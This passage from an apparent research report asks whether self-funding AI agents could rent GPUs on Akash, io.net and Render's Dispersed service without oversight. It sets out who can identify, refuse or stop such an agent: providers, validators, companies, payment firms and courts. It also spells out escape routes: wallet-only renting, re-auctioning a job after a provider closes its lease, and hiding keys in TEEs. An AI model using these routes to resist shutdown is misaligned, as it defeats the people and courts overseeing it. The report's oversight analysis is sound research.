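*Provider Content Moderation* (AEP-38; Murty, 2024) proposes adding tools to the providers' control panel that stop workloads from running if they violate a provider's policies. The tools would check jobs against a community database of "known offensive applications by region", which each provider could adapt. The stated motive is to protect providers and their brands, and the proposal doesn't mention AI agents.

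The page for AEP-38, last updated in July 2025, lists it as a draft with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Akash's mid-November roadmap doesn't include it. This is weak evidence that the plan has slipped, because the roadmap also omits the change to termination reasons, which Akash did complete.

At present, an agent that loses one provider can ask all the others, and they need not know why the first one closed the lease. There are not many to ask, since TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, put the average number of active providers at 58. With a shared database, one provider's complaint could reach most of the market. Refusals would still depend on somebody recognising the agent's software and on other providers choosing to use the database.

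### Akash Console and direct renting

Akash Console began as a website for people with crypto wallets and later added card payments. Akash's *Console Split* proposed separating card users from wallet users, and Akash completed the change on 21 July 2026. Card users stayed on Akash Console, while wallet users got a new program called Console Air.

| | Akash Console | Console Air |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An email address and password, or a login from another service | A wallet address |
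| Payment | Card | Crypto from the renter's own wallet |
| Who signs the transactions | Console, through a wallet it manages for the user | The renter |
| What the operator could do | Close the account, and probably end its deployments | Withdraw the program, though the renter could use another one |

Card payments account for more than 85% of spending on Console, Akash's main website. This figure predates the split and leaves out renters who use Akash's command-line program, so the share for the whole network is probably lower. Still, most of the money spent through Console came from people whose bank or card company knew who they were. Javed's *Q4 2025 Report* adds that users can sign in through GitHub or Google, which gives one more company some information about them.

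The managed wallet gives Console's operator unusual power over users who pay by card. Only the renter can close a deployment on the blockchain, but Console signs as the renter for these users, so its operator can presumably close their deployments as well as block their accounts. Akash's roadmap also includes a plan, AEP-92, to move users' saved job specifications from their browsers to Console's database, which would give the operator a record of what each customer had asked to run.

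The terms of service for AkashChat, another Akash service, allow the operator to review content and to suspend or terminate accounts that violate its rules. The terms for Akash Homenode, a programme that lets people rent out gaming computers at home (Akash, 2026), name Overclock Labs Inc. as the contracting party and require arbitration of disputes. Neither set of terms governs Console, but they show that Overclock Labs makes ordinary contracts with users under its own name.

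Akash describes Console Air, by contrast, as open to any wallet, with "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain". The developers considered leaving wallet users to rely on third-party software but decided that this would look like a retreat from the network's permissionless roots. If Overclock Labs blocked an address in Console Air, the renter could still reach the same market through the command line.

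A self-funding agent would naturally use the wallet route, because it has a wallet and no card. It could use the managed Console only if a person lent it a card and an account, and that person would then be easy to find.

### How renters pay since March 2026

Akash once accepted only AKT, whose changing price made it hard to budget for a rental. It later allowed payment in stablecoins such as USDC, which helped revenue but reduced demand for AKT. Under AEP-76, which took effect on 23 March 2026, renters pay in dollar-denominated credits that they can obtain only by burning AKT. Akash calls the scheme burn-mint equilibrium.

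A renter hands over AKT, and the protocol takes it out of circulation, or "burns" it. In return, the renter receives Akash Compute Tokens (ACT), each worth a dollar of computing. As the job runs, the protocol destroys ACT and pays the provider in AKT at the current price:

$$A = B \cdot P_{\text{mint}} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{A}{P_{\text{settle}}}$$

Here $B$ is the amount of AKT burned, $P_{\text{mint}}$ is the dollar price of AKT at the time of the burn, and $A$ is the number of ACT the renter receives. $S$ is the amount of AKT the provider receives, and $P_{\text{settle}}$ is the dollar price of AKT when the provider gets paid.

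Suppose an agent wants $100 of credit when AKT costs $1.14. The agent burns 87.7 AKT and receives 100 ACT, enough to rent an RTX 4090 for about eleven and a half days. The provider receives $100 worth of AKT at the price when it gets paid, which is 80 AKT if the price has risen to $1.25 or 111.1 AKT if it has fallen to $0.90. This example assumes a single payment at the end and ignores a spread of 0.25%.

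Users who pay by card see none of this, because Console takes their dollars, buys AKT on the market and burns it for credits. Blockworks' *Akash Network Token Transparency Filing* states that providers are paid in ACT, but AEP-76 specifies AKT.

An agent that earns USDC first has to exchange it for AKT. Circle can freeze USDC, but not AKT or ACT. ACT credits can't move between accounts, so an agent can use them for its own leases or convert them back to AKT, but it can't sell them or give them to a copy of itself.

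But other people can pay for an agent's machine. Akash's *Multi-depositor escrow account* describes a change that lets several wallets fund the same deployment. Akash suggests using it for grants, hackathons and "automated agent funding mechanisms", and notes that the sponsor doesn't gain control over the workload. An investigator who traces the money might therefore find a sponsor who can stop contributing but can't end the job.

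Payment can also fail without anyone deciding to cut off an agent. The protocol stops issuing new ACT credits if the AKT it has set aside is worth less than 90% of all outstanding ACT, although existing credits still pay for running jobs. It also stops issuing credits when its price sources are out of date or disagree too much. AEP-76 mentions direct payment in AKT as a fallback. Without that fallback, an agent that buys credit a day at a time could lose its machine if the price of AKT crashed.

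### Agents that add machines for a known company

Javed's *Why Levangie Labs Chose Akash to Power the First Semi-Autonomous AI Organization* describes agents that rent machines on Akash without needing a human to approve each rental. Levangie Labs, founded by Brayden Levangie, sells AI systems to businesses in fields such as healthcare, patents and real estate. When its agents detect a rising workload, they rent more computing power through Akash's programming interface, and they release it when demand falls.

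Javed wrote the account for Akash's blog, and it reads like an advertisement. It omits how many machines the agents rented, what they spent and how long they ran without supervision. Still, it makes it plausible that a program can rent machines on Akash, which is consistent with the simpler EternalSeedBox experiment and the short list of steps above.

These agents are not self-funding in the sense used here. Nothing in the account suggests that they earn or hold the money. The customers presumably pay Levangie Labs, which pays for the machines. On Qu and colleagues' scale, the agents depend on a sponsor, as at level 1, but have one level 3 skill, renting new machines.

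They are also easy to hold to account, although they run on a decentralised network. A court can serve an order on Levangie Labs, which can stop its software or revoke the credentials the agents use to rent compute. If the agents rent through a managed account, the operator of Console could also cut them off. Akash has built a programming interface for such accounts, listed as AEP-63 in Valopers' *Proposals of #290*.

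Javed presents spreading work across many providers as an advantage because no single outage can take everything down. A single provider that objected to one of the agents couldn't do so either, because closing that agent's lease would remove only one machine, and the agents could rent a replacement. Anyone who wanted to stop all the agents would have to go to the company.

### The move to Solana

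Akash's blockchain currently depends on its own validators, who check transactions, add them to the record and put up AKT as security. Osuri announced in 2025 that Akash would give up this separate chain, and The Block reported that he considered Solana, a much larger blockchain, a "strong contender". In December, Akash published a formal call for proposals, in which it complained that staking ties up money that could support the marketplace and that running a whole blockchain for one application takes too much work.

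Akash (2026) confirmed the choice of Solana on 2 November 2026. It reports that governance proposal 346 passed with 97% in favour. The migration should take 24 months, and AKT holders will be able to exchange their tokens one for one.

The two teams have started technical planning for the migration, according to the announcement. Akash's roadmap lists AEP-95, a one-way bridge for moving AKT to Solana, as the first step, but gives no date for it. Renters, providers and validators still use the existing chain.

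The move to Solana has a limited effect on control over agents, because a provider will still run the container on its own machine and can still switch that machine off. The move does change who keeps the records. At present, Akash's validators could in theory agree to ignore transactions from a particular wallet, or install new software that closes its leases. They serve one application, and AKT holders vote on upgrades. Solana's validators process transactions for many applications and would have less reason to act against one Akash renter.

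Control over the marketplace's rules is more important. In its call for proposals, Akash said it wanted to outsource security but keep control of its application. If it succeeds, whoever has the authority to change the marketplace code on Solana could still alter how leases open and close. That authority may rest with AKT holders through a vote, a small group with shared keys, or Overclock Labs, a company that a court could deal with much more easily than a crowd of token holders.

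Overclock Labs already has a lot of influence over such decisions. AKT holders voted on the move, but the call for proposals named Overclock Labs as the main evaluator of the bids. The Decentralized Cloud Foundation pays for community programmes. According to Blockworks' filing, the foundation has taken on more of the work of carrying out proposals so that compliance responsibility moves away from Overclock Labs. That would make it harder to say which organisation answers for the network, but both would remain legal entities that a court can name.

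### Akash Forwards

All the rentals above start immediately and at the current price. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026), published on 17 November, announces forward contracts, which fix the terms of a sale now for GPU capacity to be delivered later. These contracts should end with the buyer getting actual use of a machine.

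A pilot for "certified participants" should start in the first quarter of 2027. Sellers have to pass a hardware check, and validators are to check the leases every hour. These checks establish that the GPUs exist and do the promised work. The announcement doesn't specify what buyers must prove or whether certification involves identity.

Whether agents can use Forwards will depend on what certification requires. If it requires identity documents, an agent without a human or corporate sponsor couldn't take part, and forward trading would be limited to vetted participants while the auction stayed open. If it covers only hardware and deposits, an agent with savings could reserve a machine months ahead. Even then, the agent would need enough revenue to commit to future rent, and the agents examined so far could hardly pay the current week's.

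### Who can stop an agent on Akash

The answers to the four questions depend on how the agent entered the market.

| | Overclock Labs | Node provider | Validators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the renter | Card users: yes, in most cases. Wallet users: address only | Address only, plus whatever the job reveals | Address only |
| Refuse the renter | On Console, yes. On the open market, no | Yes, by not bidding | Only if enough of them cooperate |
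| Stop a running job | Probably, for Console users | Yes | Not directly |
| Be compelled | Yes, as a named company | Yes, if a court can find and reach it | Difficult in practice |

Overclock Labs is the easiest party to find because it issues press releases, signs contracts and has a well-known chief executive. An order to close a Console account would probably work. The same order would achieve much less if an agent rents through its own wallet, because Overclock Labs controls neither the wallet nor the machine. A court might instead demand a change to the software, but on the current chain validators would have to cooperate and perhaps hold a vote.

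Validators can affect the lease but have no access to the container. If they refused an agent's transactions, it couldn't open new leases or add to its deposit, and its existing jobs would end when the deposit ran out. If the whole blockchain stopped, the containers would probably keep running for a while, since they run on the providers' systems. Either step would require many validators to act together, possibly in several countries, and stopping the chain would also affect every other customer.

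The provider is in the best position to stop an agent but often has the least reason to, because closing the lease costs it revenue. It sees a wallet address that pays on time and may not know that anything is wrong. A complaint or court order would give it a reason to act, and the public record of leases helps the sender find the right provider.

A court order to one provider doesn't bind the others. If the agent still has a working copy and some money elsewhere, it can put the job up for auction again, and another provider may accept it minutes later without knowing about the court case. The new lease is also publicly recorded, so the court can follow the agent from provider to provider as long as it keeps using the same wallet.

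## io.net: agent payments through a company's account system

An agent can rent on Akash with only a funded wallet, but on io.net it first needs an account with a company, io.net, inc. of New York. Some of the publicity for io.net's agent service suggests otherwise. On 25 March 2026, io.net launched Agent Cloud, which lets AI agents rent GPUs on their own. In the launch post on its blog, the company describes logins, KYC checks and approval workflows as barriers built for humans, and promises to remove the need for a human. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a post on a blockchain vendor's blog, claims that agents can now rent GPUs "without a single ticket, KYC form, or login".

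The company's press release, reproduced in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), is more modest. It says agents skip "enterprise onboarding and procurement processes" but doesn't mention KYC. It also offers developers spending limits and resource caps, which implies that a developer is in charge of the agent.

io.net's own documentation supports the press release and contradicts BlockEden.xyz on logins. The claim about KYC is closer to the truth, at least for opening an account.

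### What an agent needs before it can rent

Agent Cloud is a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs call outside tools. io.net's guide, *Agent Cloud*, explains how to connect programs such as Claude Code and Cursor to it. The user has to copy an API key from the io.net dashboard into the agent's settings, and the server rejects requests without a valid key, so someone must open an account before the agent can use the server.

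An app that serves many customers can pass along each customer's key so io.net can tell the customers apart. If a platform ran all its agents on a single key, io.net would see one customer, much as a model company may see only Conway and not the agents behind it.

According to io.net's *Create Account* page, a new user can register through Google, Apple, GitHub, Hugging Face, X or Worldcoin, or with an email address and a one-time code. None of the listed steps involves an identity document. How easily an investigator could identify the user depends on the method, since a Google account used for ten years could lead to a person and a new email address may not.

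io.net may learn more than the sign-up form suggests. Its *Privacy Policy*, in effect since September 2023, allows it to collect names, postal addresses and phone numbers, and to log IP addresses and access times automatically. The policy also lets io.net disclose personal information without notice in order to comply with legal process. It is two and a half years older than Agent Cloud, so the company's current practice may differ.

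The policy covers data but not io.net's grounds for closing an account, which are a matter for its terms of service. Regardless of those terms, io.net has to obey US sanctions law because it is a US company, so it can't knowingly serve a customer whom that law bars.

### One deployment, step by step

Renters on io.net pay for computing only with IO Credits, according to *card payments faqs*. These prepaid credits are worth one dollar each and, according to io.net's *IO Credits* guide, are tied to the user's account. Agent Cloud uses x402 to top up the account's credit balance when it is too low. The agent pays the bill in USDC, and io.net adds credits to the account that made the request.

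The table follows an agent that wants to run a container and doesn't have enough credits. The amount is the example in io.net's guide.

| Step | What happens | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pick hardware | The agent requests the catalogue and chooses a GPU | io.net, by rejecting the API key or leaving the hardware out |
| Ask the price | io.net estimates the cost of the configuration | io.net, by not giving a price |
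| Request deployment | The agent submits the job with its hardware and location | io.net, by rejecting the job |
| Receive the bill | io.net answers "payment required", with an amount, a token, a blockchain and an address | io.net, by returning an error instead of a bill |
| Pay | The agent sends 3.82 USDC to that address on Solana | Circle, by freezing the agent's USDC |
| Receive credits | io.net matches the payment to the bill and adds credits | The payment provider or io.net, by holding the money |
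| Retry | The agent repeats its request and the job starts | io.net, which could still reject the job |

The bill gives the amount as 3,820,000, or 3.82 USDC, because software counts USDC in millionths. The agent has to send the full amount in a single transfer. If it sends less, io.net holds the money and adds no credits until the rest arrives. The agent also has to use the address in the current bill, not an earlier one. Since the transfer needs no note to identify it, io.net presumably recognises the payment by the address it was sent to. The company can then link the wallet used for payment with the account that requested the machine.

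The bill is slightly higher than the amount missing from the account, because it includes the payment provider's fee. If the fee is a fixed share of the payment, the calculation is:

$$Q = \max\left(1,\ \frac{s}{1-f}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the bill in dollars, $s$ is the shortfall in the account, and $f$ is the provider's share. Suppose a job costs $5 and the account holds $1.26, so the shortfall is $3.74. Assuming the provider's share is 2%, the bill is $3.82. The minimum bill is $1, so an agent that is $0.10 short pays $1 and keeps the rest as credit.

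$3.82 would rent an H100 for about 84 minutes at Akash's average price. That amount is nearly four times what the eight agents on build or die appear to have earned together in 37 days.

x402 usually lets a web service sell to any program that pays. On io.net, the bill comes only after the server has accepted the agent's API key, so a wallet full of USDC is useless there without an account. The protocol does remove one human task, because nobody has to open the dashboard when the credits run low.

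io.net probably added x402 payment after the launch. Its *Overview* includes what appears to be an earlier copy of the guide, which lists three tools and doesn't mention x402. The newer guide lists eighteen tools and explains payment in detail. If payment was added later, agents using the first version could start machines but couldn't pay through Agent Cloud when their credits ran out.

#### Getting the money back

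An agent has less control over its money after converting it to credits. If a job ends early, io.net refunds the unused part in credits, not USDC. To turn purchased credits back into money, the user submits a request, which the finance team reviews by hand and typically processes within three to seven business days. Purchased credits expire after twelve months.

An agent that loses its io.net account would need somebody at the company to approve the withdrawal of its unspent credits, whereas a renter on Akash whose provider ends the lease can recover the deposit with its own transaction. This gives the agent good reason to buy io.net credits in small amounts, but it then has to make more payments, any of which the company or its payment provider could refuse.

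### What io.net runs centrally

io.net runs the systems that connect customers to GPUs in many places. Its *Architectural Layers* guide describes a login service, interfaces for renters and GPU owners, a billing system, a main database and a queue that hands out tasks. Other software starts the jobs and monitors the machines. Together, these form the orchestration layer.

Own Your Mind's *io.net*, an unsigned review, calls the project "a centralised GPU marketplace with a token". It gives io.net low marks partly because the scheduling software and the program that GPU owners install are closed source. The review is a weak source, and much of its technical description follows io.net's own documentation, but that documentation is enough to show that the company owns the important systems.

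io.net does advertise a decentralised network with "no single points of failure". This describes a private network that lets the GPU machines connect directly to each other, so that traffic can take another path if one machine fails. It doesn't help an agent whose login has stopped working, because the login service and the billing system are not part of that network.

GPU owners depend on these systems too. Their machines sign in with a token, and some older tokens expired after 365 days. In May 2025, io.net warned that this could cause authentication errors and take the machines offline. A working machine couldn't rejoin the network without a token that io.net accepted, even if its owner wanted to keep renting it out.

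| Event | New jobs | Running jobs |
|---|---|---|
| io.net blocks one account | That account can't start any | io.net could probably end them at once, or let the paid time run out |
| io.net's central systems fail | Nobody can start any | Some might continue, but renters couldn't extend them |
| A GPU owner disconnects a machine | Renters can choose another machine | The job on that machine stops |

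The first row depends on an inference. Agent Cloud has a command that terminates a deployment, and the renter's request passes through io.net's servers, so the company could presumably issue the same command without the renter. Even if it didn't, a renter whose account was blocked couldn't buy more compute time.

The effects of a complete failure of io.net's systems would be less predictable. The company manages containers with Kubernetes, a common program that normally leaves them running when its central manager fails, but the renter might still lose contact with them. io.net describes tunnels in which one of its servers passes traffic between an engineer's computer and the rented machine. If an agent ran its main program elsewhere and reached its model through such a tunnel, a failure of that server would cut it off from the model while the GPU was still running. Other kinds of rental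 may use a different connection.

io.net's agent server is just one way to reach its services, but the alternatives lead to the same company, whereas a renter on Akash can bypass Overclock Labs.

### Regional and network hardware

io.net's catalogue contains two kinds of hardware. Regional hardware has a text label and a location, such as one A6000 GPU in the United States or eight H100s in Canada. Network hardware has a number and no listed location. An agent that rents a virtual machine can choose either kind. For a container, it can get a price for either but can currently deploy only on network hardware.

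The distinction matters because whoever owns the machine can switch it off. *Agent Cloud* explains the labels but doesn't identify the owners. The regional labels resemble cloud companies' names for fixed server packages, so io.net may be reselling those companies' capacity. Network hardware may be machines that independent owners connect through io.net's own program. Both are guesses based on the labels, and *Architectural Layers* attributes the GPU pool only to "verified partners".

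If the guess about regional hardware is right, renting that hardware involves at least two companies that keep customer accounts, io.net and the cloud company. The cloud company would have io.net as its customer and might not know about the agent. It could still end the rental, and a court could order it to.

Independent owners can be much smaller. In 2025, io.net accepted Macs from suppliers, with prices from $0.10 an hour for a basic M4. To earn rewards, owners need an io.net account, a Solana wallet that they control, and a deposit of io.net's token. The renter may never learn the owner's identity, but io.net would have at least an account and a wallet address to give an investigator, and probably a record of which job ran on which machine.

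### Fake machines and control over the supply

io.net also decides which machines count as part of its network. Own Your Mind attributes the fake sign-ups of 2024 to a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. io.net's press release of March 2026 advertised "over 10,000 GPUs", a much more believable number than the 327,000 registered devices.

The company now tests machines before it pays for their availability. A machine needs five hours of uninterrupted uptime, the required deposit and a sufficient connection. io.net checks it again before each hourly payment by testing whether the hardware can do the computing it is supposed to.

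These rules have also affected owners who had done nothing wrong. In July, apparently of 2024, io.net stopped paying rewards for all Threadripper processors after reports that malicious actors were trying to add them to the reward system. In April 2025, it gave owners of certain M2 Macs less than three weeks to replace them with newer models. If the old Mac hadn't earned rewards continuously for the previous three hours, io.net automatically blocked its replacement.

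Own Your Mind reports that holders of io.net's token, unlike AKT holders, have no vote on such decisions. The company can impose a rule on every machine on the network, so an owner willing to host a particular agent couldn't do so there without io.net's cooperation.

The same control could help a court stop a job. If a GPU owner ignores an order, io.net can stop sending work to that owner's machines. It may not be able to switch off a computer in somebody's home, but it could close the renter's account and disconnect the renter from the machine.

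### Are self-funding agents using it?

There is little evidence so far that self-funding agents rent on io.net. The press release describes a product in early access, and *Agent Cloud* gives no figures for x402 payments. The guide's examples involve people who delegate a task to an agent. In one, a developer asks an agent to find the cheapest group of four H100s and deploy "my PyTorch image" (PyTorch is software for building AI models). The developer, not the agent, supplies the job and presumably the money.

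The press release gives a similar picture, citing users of OpenClaw, an agent program, who reported bills of more than $3,600 a month from runaway workflows. io.net presents better price information as a way to avoid such mistakes. An agent that spends its developer's money is at level 1 on Qu and colleagues' scale, even if nobody approves the individual payments.

io.net does have paying customers, if its own figures are right. Own Your Mind repeats the company's claim that quarterly revenue rose from $3.1 million at the end of 2024 to $5.7 million in early 2025, and notes that no independent audit has confirmed it. In any case, that growth came a year before Agent Cloud and can't be evidence of demand from agents.

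Better evidence would be hard to collect. Solana's records are public, so a researcher who knew io.net's payment addresses could count the transfers. But a transfer looks the same whether an agent spends its own earnings or a developer's deposit. The researcher would also have to trace where the money in each paying wallet came from and find out who controlled its key.

### Who can stop an agent on io.net

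| | io.net | GPU owner | Payment provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the renter | Partly, through the login, IP address and payments | Probably only with io.net's help | Card users: usually. USDC users: depends on its checks |
| Refuse the renter | Yes | At least by withdrawing the machine | Yes, by rejecting payments |
| Stop a running job | Probably | Yes, by switching off the machine | No, but it can prevent further top-ups |
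| Be compelled | Yes, as a US company | Yes, if a court can find and reach it | Yes, as a named company |

For ordinary purchases on the dashboard, *IO Credits* names Stripe as the payment provider for cards and Spherepay for USDC. The x402 instructions mention a payment provider's fee but don't name the provider, which may also be Spherepay.

An order to io.net should be much more effective than an order to one Akash provider, which doesn't bind the other providers. If io.net blocks an account, the agent using it loses access to every machine on the network.

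io.net still has to recognise the agent. A login and a payment don't reveal whether a customer's software is running without supervision. Confidential machines, whose hardware hides the job's contents, could make this harder. For now, io.net rents them out only on request, and customers have to email the company with details of their project.

The person behind a closed account could also register again under another login. To detect this, io.net could check new accounts for the same IP address, payment wallet or container image. It keeps records for the whole network, so it has more to compare than any single provider on Akash, but someone at the company would have to decide to check.

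## Render: a network that approves its operators

io.net will open an account for anyone with an email address. The Render Network Foundation, which oversees the Render marketplace, requires a legal name and a home address from anyone who rents a GPU for general computing, and it also decides whose machines may join. Render's original business is narrower. It turns 3D scenes into images and animations, and an agent couldn't run there at all.

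### How Render processes a scene

Rendering is the calculation that turns a 3D scene into finished images. Jules Urbach, chief executive of the graphics company OTOY, founded Render to connect artists who needed rendering with owners of idle GPUs. According to the Render Network Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Render's token launched in 2017, the network opened to the public in 2020, and its GPUs have produced over 50 million frames.

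An artist uploads a scene, picks a price tier, checks the estimated cost and adds money to an account. The network then distributes the frames among its nodes. Ten seconds of film at 24 frames a second is 240 frames, which many machines can render at the same time. Coinfeeds' *Render Network* describes reputation scores for operators and artists, which help assign jobs. The top tier offers the highest security, at about the price of a cloud service like AWS.

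According to Render Network's documentation, the artist reviews and approves the returned frames, and can request a new node if any contain errors. A botched frame usually looks wrong, so checking by eye avoids much of the problem Xu left open, which is how to prove that a distant GPU ran the right job. A customer who rents a GPU to run a language model has no equally simple test.

Render charges a 5% fee on completed jobs. It uses the rest of the money from card payments to buy and burn its token, RENDER. Operators earn newly issued RENDER.

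An agent can't run on this service because the customer supplies a scene, not a program. One of three rendering engines (OctaneRender, Blender Cycles or Redshift) produces the images, and the job ends with the last frame. An agent could still be a customer, since software can submit scenes through Render's API. An agent that sold animations could order its frames there while running elsewhere.

### General computing on Dispersed

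Render added general computing through two proposals that RENDER holders voted on. In April 2025, Render Network (2025) announced that the first, RNP-019, had passed by about 2.9 million votes to 7,100. It started a trial with consumer GPUs such as the RTX 4090. The second, the Render Network Foundation's *RNP-021* (2025), proposed adding datacenter chips, with a total capacity of up to 1,200 Nvidia H200s or the equivalent. Both proposals won approval (Dispersed, 2026). Render's computing service, which began as the Render Compute Network, is now called Dispersed.

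Customers send Dispersed a container, much as they do on Akash. Dispersed's *Secure, On-Demand Compute for AI Jobs* lists training, simulation, video processing, language-model inference and "agentic automation" among the suitable jobs, so the service accepts the kind of work a self-funding agent would need a GPU for.

It is less clear whether a container can run for weeks. Dispersed advertises "No persistent infrastructure" and shuts machines down as soon as a job finishes. But a program that serves a language model keeps waiting for the next request, so it doesn't finish by itself. The renter terms set no maximum job length, and RNP-021 gives the example of a customer booking 200 H100s for a week. An agent's model could probably run on Dispersed for days or longer, but the agent would have to keep its memory and wallet key elsewhere because Dispersed tears down the container when the job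 ends.

For large orders like the 200 H100s, RNP-021 allows the Foundation to buy the GPU time from an outside supplier and pass it on, so the supplier might not know who ordered the machines.

### What a renter has to provide

Software can start jobs on Dispersed, but it can't open an account without giving false information. Dispersed's user terms (2026), in effect since 21 May, require every renter to be at least 18 and to submit a full legal name, email address, nationality and residential address. The Foundation may also ask for documents such as government identification and can suspend anyone who doesn't supply them.

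Renters normally pay by card or gift code, and they must keep a valid payment method on file that Dispersed can charge automatically. An agent holding USDC couldn't pay with it unless the Foundation agreed to an exception. A person could open an account and let an agent use it, but Dispersed would still bill that person, even if the agent repaid them from its earnings.

The identity checks may be weaker than they sound. In its separate operator terms, Dispersed (2026) promises "reasonable efforts" to check every renter's identity and background before granting access, but it also disclaims any assurance that anyone has vetted the renters and warns that some may be "bad actors". Companies often include such disclaimers to limit their liability, so this one doesn't prove that the checks are lax. But the Foundation can decide when to ask for documents, and if it rarely asks, it may not notice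 a false name.

Dispersed promises developers that it has no APIs that "log, gate, and restrict use", but its terms require a home address, which restricts who can use it.

Some evidence suggests that software already buys computing on Dispersed. In April 2026, Manifest Network and Sarson Funds demonstrated what Dispersed (2026) summarises as "AI agents hiring GPUs". Their applications split a query into several tasks and choose the cheapest suitable hardware for each. Nothing in the account suggests that the agents earned the money they spent. Like Levangie Labs' agents on Akash, they show automated purchasing rather than self-funding.

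### How operators join and leave

GPU owners who want to render scenes fill in a form and wait for the Render team to contact them, according to Render Network's *How to get started as a Node Operator*. The wait may be long because, according to an undated Render Network waitlist form, rendering needed no additional nodes at the time.

Applicants to Dispersed submit a benchmark result and an internet speed test. Render Network's *Render Compute Network GPU Compute Node Waitlist FAQ* advises them not to buy hardware just to join, because an application doesn't guarantee a place. Until May 2026, Dispersed accepted operators only from the United States and Canada.

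Operators must also give the Foundation their name, birth date, nationality and address. They may not run a node on a virtual machine or on hardware from another provider unless the Foundation authorises it. This rule makes it more likely that the person in the Foundation's files controls the machine. The Foundation can suspend operators who don't meet its security requirements or who fail to provide documents, and it reserves the right to disable anyone's access for any reason and without notice.

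Once approved, an operator installs a client program, and the network assigns jobs to the machine. Dispersed's *Quick Start Guide for Node Operators* warns that a job can access anything the computer can reach on its disk or over the network. Operators therefore have good reason to care who the renters are, but little chance to find out. Dispersed makes them responsible for monitoring what renters do on their machines but forbids them to copy or try to access job data. An operator who followed both rules might notice unusual activity but couldn't open the container to see whether it held an agent.

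An operator who suspects misuse can cut off the renter at once, but this may be expensive. RNP-021 sets the weekly reward for jobs as follows:

$$R = 25 \times m \times \frac{h}{168}$$

Here $R$ is the reward in RENDER, $m$ is a multiplier for the hardware (1 for an RTX 4090, 5 for an H200), and $h$ is the number of hours worked out of the 168 in a week. An H200 that works for 100 hours earns about 74 RENDER. If those hours all belong to one job and the operator abandons it for any reason, the operator loses the whole reward and its reputation score falls. By contrast, a provider on Akash keeps what it earned before closing the lease.

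If the Foundation ends the job and the operator is not at fault, the operator is still paid for the work done. An operator who has doubts about a renter is therefore better off reporting the job to the Foundation and waiting for a decision.

### The roles of OTOY and the Foundation

OTOY handed stewardship of the network to the newly formed Foundation in 2023. OTOY still runs rendernetwork.com, the network's largest service, where artists submit their scenes. RNP-021 also names OTOY as a committed customer for the datacenter GPUs, which the company wants for its own image and video platform.

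The Foundation admits operators, pays their rewards and is the legal party to the terms that Dispersed's renters accept. It is a Cayman Islands entity with a board of directors. Token holders vote on proposals, but according to Render Network, its team reviews each proposal between the first vote and the final one. The Foundation has also kept a freeze authority over RENDER, which lets it block accounts that hold the token. An agent that saved its earnings in RENDER would therefore risk having them frozen, much as it would with USDC.

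### A scorecard of 14 networks

Own Your Mind's newsletter issue *Distributed hardware, centralised control* (29 June 2026) rates 14 computing networks on how decentralised their infrastructure is. The rating is based on who runs the nodes, who owns the hardware, and whether anyone can take part without permission. A high score is supposed to mean the network would keep working if any single organisation failed.

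| Network | Score out of 20 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 16 | About 7,000 nodes in 67 countries, open to any operator |
| Morpheus | 15 | Open marketplace of independent providers |
| Nosana | 14 | Open GPU hosting with many registered machines |
| Golem | 14 | Anyone can join as a provider or a customer |
| Akash | 12 | Deployment without permission |
| io.net | 10 | GPUs from many countries, but a centralised core platform |
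| Phala | 8 | Still at an early stage |
| Render | 6 | Many registered operators, but the network requires permission |

The other six networks score between 9 and 12. Render's position at the bottom is plausible, since its own documents confirm that the Foundation chooses the operators. The exact scores are less trustworthy because they are one newsletter's judgment, with a line or two of reasons for each and no formula for repeating the scoring. Phala and Render also score low for different reasons, so the two-point difference between them doesn't mean much.

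The author discloses holding AKT, RENDER and the tokens of Golem and Morpheus, and so has a financial interest in four of the networks. Render still ranks last, but Golem and Morpheus are both in the top four.

The size of Render's network is also uncertain. Own Your Mind counts about 15,670 registered operators, Dispersed advertises 10,000 GPU nodes online, and the Foundation's FAQ offers artists "hundreds of GPUs". These figures may refer to different services and dates. io.net's fake sign-ups showed that registrations are a poor measure of how many machines are available.

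### Open entry for owners and anonymous access for renters

The scorecard rates how freely owners can supply machines. It doesn't cover whether renters have to identify themselves, and a network can be strict with one group and open to the other.

| | Someone knows the renter's name | The renter may be only a wallet address |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owners can offer machines without approval | Akash, for customers who pay by card | Akash, for customers who pay from a wallet |
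| One organisation decides which machines take part | Dispersed | Conway Cloud |

Flux's score of 16 therefore doesn't show whether an agent could rent there by itself. That depends on Flux's rules for accounts and payments.

Open entry for GPU owners mainly affects how much one owner's refusal to rent restricts an agent. Anonymous access affects whether an investigator can find the person behind the agent, but control over supply does help enforce identity checks. The Foundation must approve every node on Dispersed, and nodes take their jobs from the network, so an operator can't use Dispersed to serve renters the Foundation has turned away.

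### If an agent rented on Dispersed

The Foundation could identify the account holder if the details on file were true. It could shut the agent out of every node by closing the account. It could also end a running job at any time, which the operator terms allow it to do manually or automatically. Render has no equivalent of Akash's notice periods.

A court could compel the Foundation, but a court outside the Cayman Islands might need a Cayman court's help to enforce its order. That could take longer than enforcing an order against io.net, a US company. The Foundation might also cooperate voluntarily, because its terms let it disclose data to law enforcement. OTOY could presumably close its rendering customers' accounts, but it has no stated power over jobs on Dispersed.

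The operator wouldn't know the renter's name but could disconnect the machine, and a court in the operator's country could order them to do so. The Foundation has the operator's name and home address on file, so finding the operator should be easier than on Akash, where an investigator may have only a wallet address.

Resellers could leave a gap in the Foundation's records. Dispersed's renters include those who come through other companies that use its API, and the Foundation might know only the company, not the agent or its creator. Renters may not give third parties access without written consent, so the Foundation should at least know which companies resell its GPUs. An investigator would have to ask the reseller for the customer's name.

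## Confidential machines: what a provider can do when it cannot see the workload

Dispersed forbids its operators from looking at a renter's data, but an operator who ignored the rule might still be able to see it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) enforces a similar rule in hardware by hiding part of the machine's memory from everything outside the TEE, including the machine's owner. A self-funding agent's wallet key is the most important thing to hide.

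Developers also use TEEs to convince outsiders that nobody is secretly operating an agent. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with exclusive control of its own account on X. The project aimed to prove that no human was "pulling the strings" after setup. People who send money to an agent have a similar concern, because a developer with a copy of the wallet's key could empty it.

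### How a TEE protects a wallet key

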